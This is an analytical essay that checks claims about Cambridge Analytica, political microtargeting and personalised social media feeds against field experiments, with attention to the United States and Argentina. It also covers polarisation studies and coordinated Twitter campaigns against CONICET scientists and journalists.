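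A later experiment gives some idea of what such advertising can do. In *A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment Shows How Digital Advertising Affects Voter Turnout* (2023), Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues studied an $8.9 million campaign against Trump in five battleground states in 2020. A random group of voters saw none of the advertisements. The campaign had no detectable effect on overall turnout. It raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points among people leaning towards Joe Biden and lowered it by about 0.3 points among people leaning towards Trump, and the difference between these two effects was only just statistically significant.

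If Trump's advertising had produced the same effect in reverse on every registered voter in the three states that decided the 2016 election, it would have moved the margin by roughly 0.35% of registered voters. That is about 26,000 votes in Michigan, which he won by 10,704, but about 12,000 in Wisconsin, which he won by 22,748, and about 30,000 in Pennsylvania, which he won by 44,292. Without that effect, he would have lost Michigan but still become president. An effect near the top of the experiment's margin of error would be just about large enough to cover his margins in all three states.

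So nobody can rule out that online advertising tipped such a close election, but the same is true of almost anything else that moved a few votes in a thousand. The calculation also compares advertising with no advertising at all, so the effect of Cambridge Analytica's profiles must be smaller, and could easily be zero. Other evidence supports a low estimate. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram Before the 2020 US Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) removed political advertisements from the feeds of a random share of some 63,000 users for six weeks. They found no detectable effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

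### Brexit and Argentina

Magnani's 2017 claim that the firm had also advised the campaign for Brexit is mostly wrong, though it was reasonable at the time, since Nix himself boasted of it. The ICO found that the firm had analysed some membership data from the anti-EU party UKIP for Leave.EU, one of the campaigns to leave, and that the work went no further. Kogan's data couldn't have played a part, because the data he passed on was about American voters. AggregateIQ, a Canadian company with close ties to SCL, did place Facebook advertisements for the official campaign, Vote Leave, using data from Vote Leave and Facebook's ordinary tools.

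Byline Times (2020) objected that the press was treating a letter of limited scope as if it cleared everyone involved in the referendum. The objection is fair, since the ICO had also fined Vote Leave and Leave.EU over their own handling of personal data. But Byline Times also said that no informed person had ever alleged a link between Cambridge Analytica and the Leave campaigns. Magnani had alleged one, and Vercelli reports that two of the firm's former employees called Facebook data key to the result.

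The evidence is weaker for Argentina. Channel 4 secretly filmed the firm's executives claiming to have worked on more than 200 elections around the world, including Argentina's. The country's electoral court opened an inquiry in March 2018, and Mauricio Macri's government denied any involvement, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Electoral body to investigate Cambridge Analytica activity in Argentina* (2018). The inquiry reached no conclusive result. Nix told a British parliamentary committee that his company had worked in Argentina. In the same exchange, reproduced by IHU (2019), he acknowledged a company note about an "anti-Kirchner" campaign, aimed at the movement that governed the country until 2015. The note describes a proposal awaiting an answer, so it isn't evidence that the campaign took place.

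The story spread anyway, and the Asociación por los Derechos Civiles (2019), an Argentine civil rights group, thought Netflix's documentary about the affair had contributed to a feeling that companies track everything people do online and use it to direct their votes. Argentina's elections that year did not fit this idea well. El Cronista's *Cambridge Analytica, Trump y Macri* notes that people had credited Macri's 2015 victory to data techniques borrowed from Obama. His coalition probably used the same methods in the August 2019 primaries, but it lost by about 16 points.

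## Do personalised feeds divide the public and weaken democracy?

A campaign that microtargets voters decides who gets which message. Magnani's broader worry is that social networks sort people even when no campaign is trying to. Each user sees a *feed*, a stream of posts that an algorithm has usually chosen and ordered, and no two feeds are quite the same.

In his 2017 article, Magnani traces the problem to a time before social networks. He quotes the sociologist Manuel Castells, who wrote in 1996 that identities were becoming more specific and harder to share. Newspapers, radio and television countered this a little, because everyone heard the same thing and a politician who wanted a majority had to say something most of the audience would accept. Feeds removed that constraint. Their algorithms keep people looking at the screen by offering more of what interested them before, so "two neighbours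 can live in totally different realities". Magnani fears that society is splitting into watertight compartments, which makes any common political project very difficult.

Magnani thinks this also changes what politicians offer. A party can court each group with its own small measure. His example is Mauricio Macri's party, which let pets travel on the Buenos Aires underground while the government cut science and health programmes.

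The argument depends on people getting their news mostly from feeds. Magnani says that 38% of Americans got their news mainly from social networks, and that Latin America was heading the same way. But in the Pew Research Center survey he cites, 38% often got news online by any route, and only 18% often got it from social media.

Eli Pariser, an American activist, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. A filter bubble is the narrow view of the world that personalised selection may give each user. IHU Unisinos (2019), the site of a Brazilian university institute, quotes his claim that there is no longer a standard Google, because different people get different results. Pariser also compares the screen to a one-way mirror, which reflects the user's interests while algorithms watch what they click.

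Pariser describes each user as alone in a "filter bubble". Magnani sometimes describes users as isolated too, but his compartments can also hold whole groups, and people who share a compartment can still organise. He doesn't use Pariser's term in the 2017 article or in the Ayala interview, and it is unknown whether *La jaula del confort* uses it.

Magnani argues that feeds narrow what people see, that this narrowing polarises them, and that organised groups exploit the feeds. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

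### Do feeds narrow what people see?

Personalised feeds do divide the public somewhat, at least on Facebook. In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues found that the median American user in 2020 got about half of their content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and about 15% from people and pages on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

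Much of that imbalance comes from people's choice of friends. To isolate the algorithm's effect, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, recruited about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months around the 2020 US election, they gave a random group of them a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. According to *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), the usual algorithm showed people more like-minded and uncivil content than the chronological feed did, and less content from moderate sources. But the chronological feed also contained more posts from untrustworthy sources.

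The evidence for Pariser's claim about Google is weaker. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies of Google's search engine and YouTube found little evidence of filter bubbles.

Magnani describes compartments across a whole society, though, and an experiment that changes a few thousand feeds can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) tried to find out with a computer model in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*. They fitted the model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022, then simulated giving every user a chronological feed. In every simulated month, people spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of different groups of accounts overlapped more.

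This is the best support for Magnani's picture, but it's only a simulation. The simulated debate is more segregated than the real one was, and the model assumes that politicians and news outlets would keep posting exactly as before.

### Does a narrower feed polarise people?

Researchers often measure *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. They ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees.

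The 2020 experiments found no detectable effect on polarisation. In a three-month study of about 23,000 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues cut the share of like-minded content by about a third for a randomly chosen group. The group saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. Guess and colleagues' chronological feed made no detectable difference to polarisation either. In a companion experiment, they removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Participants saw less political news and knew less about current events, but were no less polarised.

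Critics have two main objections to these experiments. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the comparison group wasn't getting Facebook's ordinary algorithm. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* explains the other problem, spillover, in which a chronological feed still contains posts that friends found through their own algorithmic feeds and passed on. The experiments therefore reduced algorithmic influence somewhat but didn't remove it.

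Like-minded company can polarise people in other settings. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, describes a British experiment by Hobolt and colleagues (2024) in which people discussed immigration policy on Zoom, in groups that either shared a political outlook or mixed several. The like-minded groups ended up more polarised. But a live conversation among people who agree exposes them to like-minded views much more intensely than a feed in which a friend's political post appears between holiday photographs.

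Changing the tone of a feed has had more effect than changing its sources. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues studied about 1,250 users of X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 US campaign. A browser extension identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and moved them down the feed for some people and up for others. After ten days, people who saw less of this material felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder by about the same amount.

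*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a larger and longer test, which tried five alternative algorithms with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. One algorithm promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion and demoted toxic ones, and another added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics. Together, the five narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the change reverses two or three years of growth. But on the researchers' broader index of polarisation, the reduction was tiny, at 0.03 standard deviations.

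Of the five algorithms, the one that added news came closest to opening up a filter bubble, and it was one of only two that significantly reduced polarisation on their own. This is modest evidence for Magnani. Six months of treatment had no more effect than the ten days in Piccardi and colleagues' study, so the benefits may not build up over time. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, which would have diluted any effect.

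The new algorithms also cut use of Facebook and Reddit by less than half a minute a day and slightly increased use of X. If these results hold up, platforms can make their feeds less divisive without losing much of the attention they sell to advertisers.

### What happens when the algorithm is switched on?

The 2020 experiments took the algorithm away from people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues also gave it to people who weren't. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. About three quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed, and the rest the chronological one.

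Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's opinions to the right. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, and neither change altered affective polarisation. The researchers found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists. People kept following those accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so turning it off didn't reverse its effect.

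That explanation is plausible, but the two groups were different kinds of people. Those on the chronological feed had rejected X's default setting and may have reacted to the algorithm more strongly than a typical user would.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Removing an algorithm can have no effect even if introducing it had a large one. The experiments also changed different aspects of the feed, and a feed with fewer like-minded sources can be just as hostile as before. The outcomes differed too. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that views on current issues shift more easily than party loyalties, which may take longer than a few weeks to move. Some effects are also too small for most studies to find. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only changes larger than about 0.12 standard deviations, four times the effect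 that Stray and colleagues later detected.

The shift on X fits what Magnani told Ayala in 2021 better than the split between neighbours he described in 2017, since a feed that pushes its users in one political direction might even bring some of them closer together. In the 2021 interview, he called platforms vectors of power and manipulation that run from corporations in rich countries to the rest of the world. He said the stimuli were still chaotic because many companies were competing for people's attention, and that they would be much more serious as part of a plan for social control.

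It is also uncertain how much any of this weakens democracy. Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for political violence, and acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether affective polarisation leads people to support undemocratic behaviour.

### How did Argentine Twitter divide?

Nearly all these experiments were American. The best evidence on Argentina comes from Ernesto Calvo, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, and Natalia Aruguete, an Argentine communication researcher. They study who shares what with whom.

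Calvo's earlier book examined tweets about Alberto Nisman, a prosecutor who died of a gunshot wound in January 2015, days after accusing President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner of a cover-up. Aruguete (2016), who interviewed Calvo about the book for *Página/12*, describes a divided network and says that mass media coverage mirrored and encouraged the divide. Twitter didn't introduce its feed algorithm until 2016, so Argentines had already split into camps on a mostly chronological feed, by choosing whom to follow and what to pass on.

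The two researchers explain how this works in their 2020 book, *Fake news, trolls y otros encantos* ("Fake News, Trolls and Other Charms"), which Yuhjtman (2021) reviewed under the same title. People enjoy interpreting events in ways that confirm what they already believe, and enjoy it more when others join in. They retweet messages that fit those beliefs and ignore the rest. Each retweet passes the message to like-minded followers, so a story can spread through one community and hardly reach the next. In this account, a "symbiosis" between the platform's algorithms and its users' behaviour shapes the network.

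The main case is the disappearance of Santiago Maldonado in August 2017, when security forces broke up a protest by an indigenous Mapuche community. At first the story circulated only among opposition users and media. Once it was too big for people close to the government to ignore, each side told it differently. The government's version came from politicians and major media, while the opposition's had begun with users who had little influence. Magnani's neighbours could have lived in different realities that month, but the people they followed had done much of the filtering.

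Calvo and Aruguete found that the 2018 debate on legalising abortion was less polarised than the one over the Maldonado case, and harder for organised groups to manipulate. The issue cut across party lines and drew in people who usually stayed out of political arguments. Both debates took place on the same platform, only months apart, so the algorithm alone can't easily explain the difference. Yuhjtman cautions that Calvo and Aruguete aren't neutral observers, and that their account of the Maldonado case leans towards the opposition of the time.

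### Who was tweeting against the scientists?

Magnani's own Argentine example is about organised accounts. In December 2016 researchers protested because CONICET, the national science agency, had cut its intake of new researchers from 943 to 385. Pablo González studied 156,000 Twitter interactions about the dispute, among 29,000 users between 10 and 21 December, for the science website El Gato y la Caja. Magnani reports that the hostile tweets came from a fairly small number of accounts that were active mainly during weekday working hours, while support for the scientists came from a looser network and was more spread out in time.

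This pattern suggests coordination because people with a personal grievance tend to tweet in the evenings and at weekends too, while people doing a job stop when they leave work. News events can't easily explain it, since both sides were reacting to the same protests. Magnani concludes that someone probably orchestrated the attack to make it look as if much of the public opposed the scientists.

But timing can't show who that was. Office workers also tweet from their desks, and a small group of enthusiasts who retweet each other can look a lot like a paid team. Tying the accounts to the government would take evidence such as a payroll or leaked instructions. The study also couldn't show that the tweets changed anyone's mind, and Magnani admits it is hard to know how far such campaigns succeed.

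The study period also ended just as the argument began to grow. Chiavassa Ferreyra and Céspedes (2021), in *Fake news, abordaje mediático y desinformación en torno a CONICET*, report that a list of CONICET's "20 worst" research projects began to spread widely on 21 December. The next day the traditional newspaper *Clarín* ran an article about the mockery of research on *Star Wars* and *The Lion King*. The article drew 1,215 comments and, whoever started the attack, brought it to people who had never seen the tweets.

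This counts against the idea of watertight compartments, because a campaign that imitates public opinion would fail if it couldn't reach people who don't already agree with it.

Later evidence makes the claim of organised attacks in Argentina more credible. Amnistía Internacional's *El debate público limitado* (2018) examined 354,000 tweets from October and November 2017 about nine journalists and two human rights activists. It found coordinated abuse from automated accounts, trolls, ordinary followers and real political figures, largely aligned with the government. Amnesty had a stake in the matter, since its own spokeswoman was one of the targets, but it declined to blame a single "call centre" because the attackers had no central organisation. It argued that such attacks push people into censoring themselves, which would harm democratic debate even if nobody's opinions changed.

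The tools have since improved. *Granjas de teléfonos, bots, trolls e IA*, a report from UADE, a private university in Buenos Aires, describes banks of phones that run fake accounts. It also counts at least four political deepfakes around Argentina's 2025 elections. The report says researchers agree that these practices affect which topics people discuss, but still dispute their direct effect on votes.

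Nobody has tested a real campaign of this kind in a randomised experiment, but Eady and colleagues (2023) carefully studied Russian accounts in the 2016 US election. They surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users and checked which of the accounts' posts could have reached them. The researchers found that 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and they found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

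While Magnani was writing in March 2017, huge crowds marched in support of Argentina's teachers and on the anniversary of the 1976 coup. He took this as proof that politics could still bind very different people together. Government supporters also organised a march, "in defence of democracy". The marches are good evidence that feeds had not left everyone alone in a private reality, but much weaker evidence against division, since the two camps marched separately.
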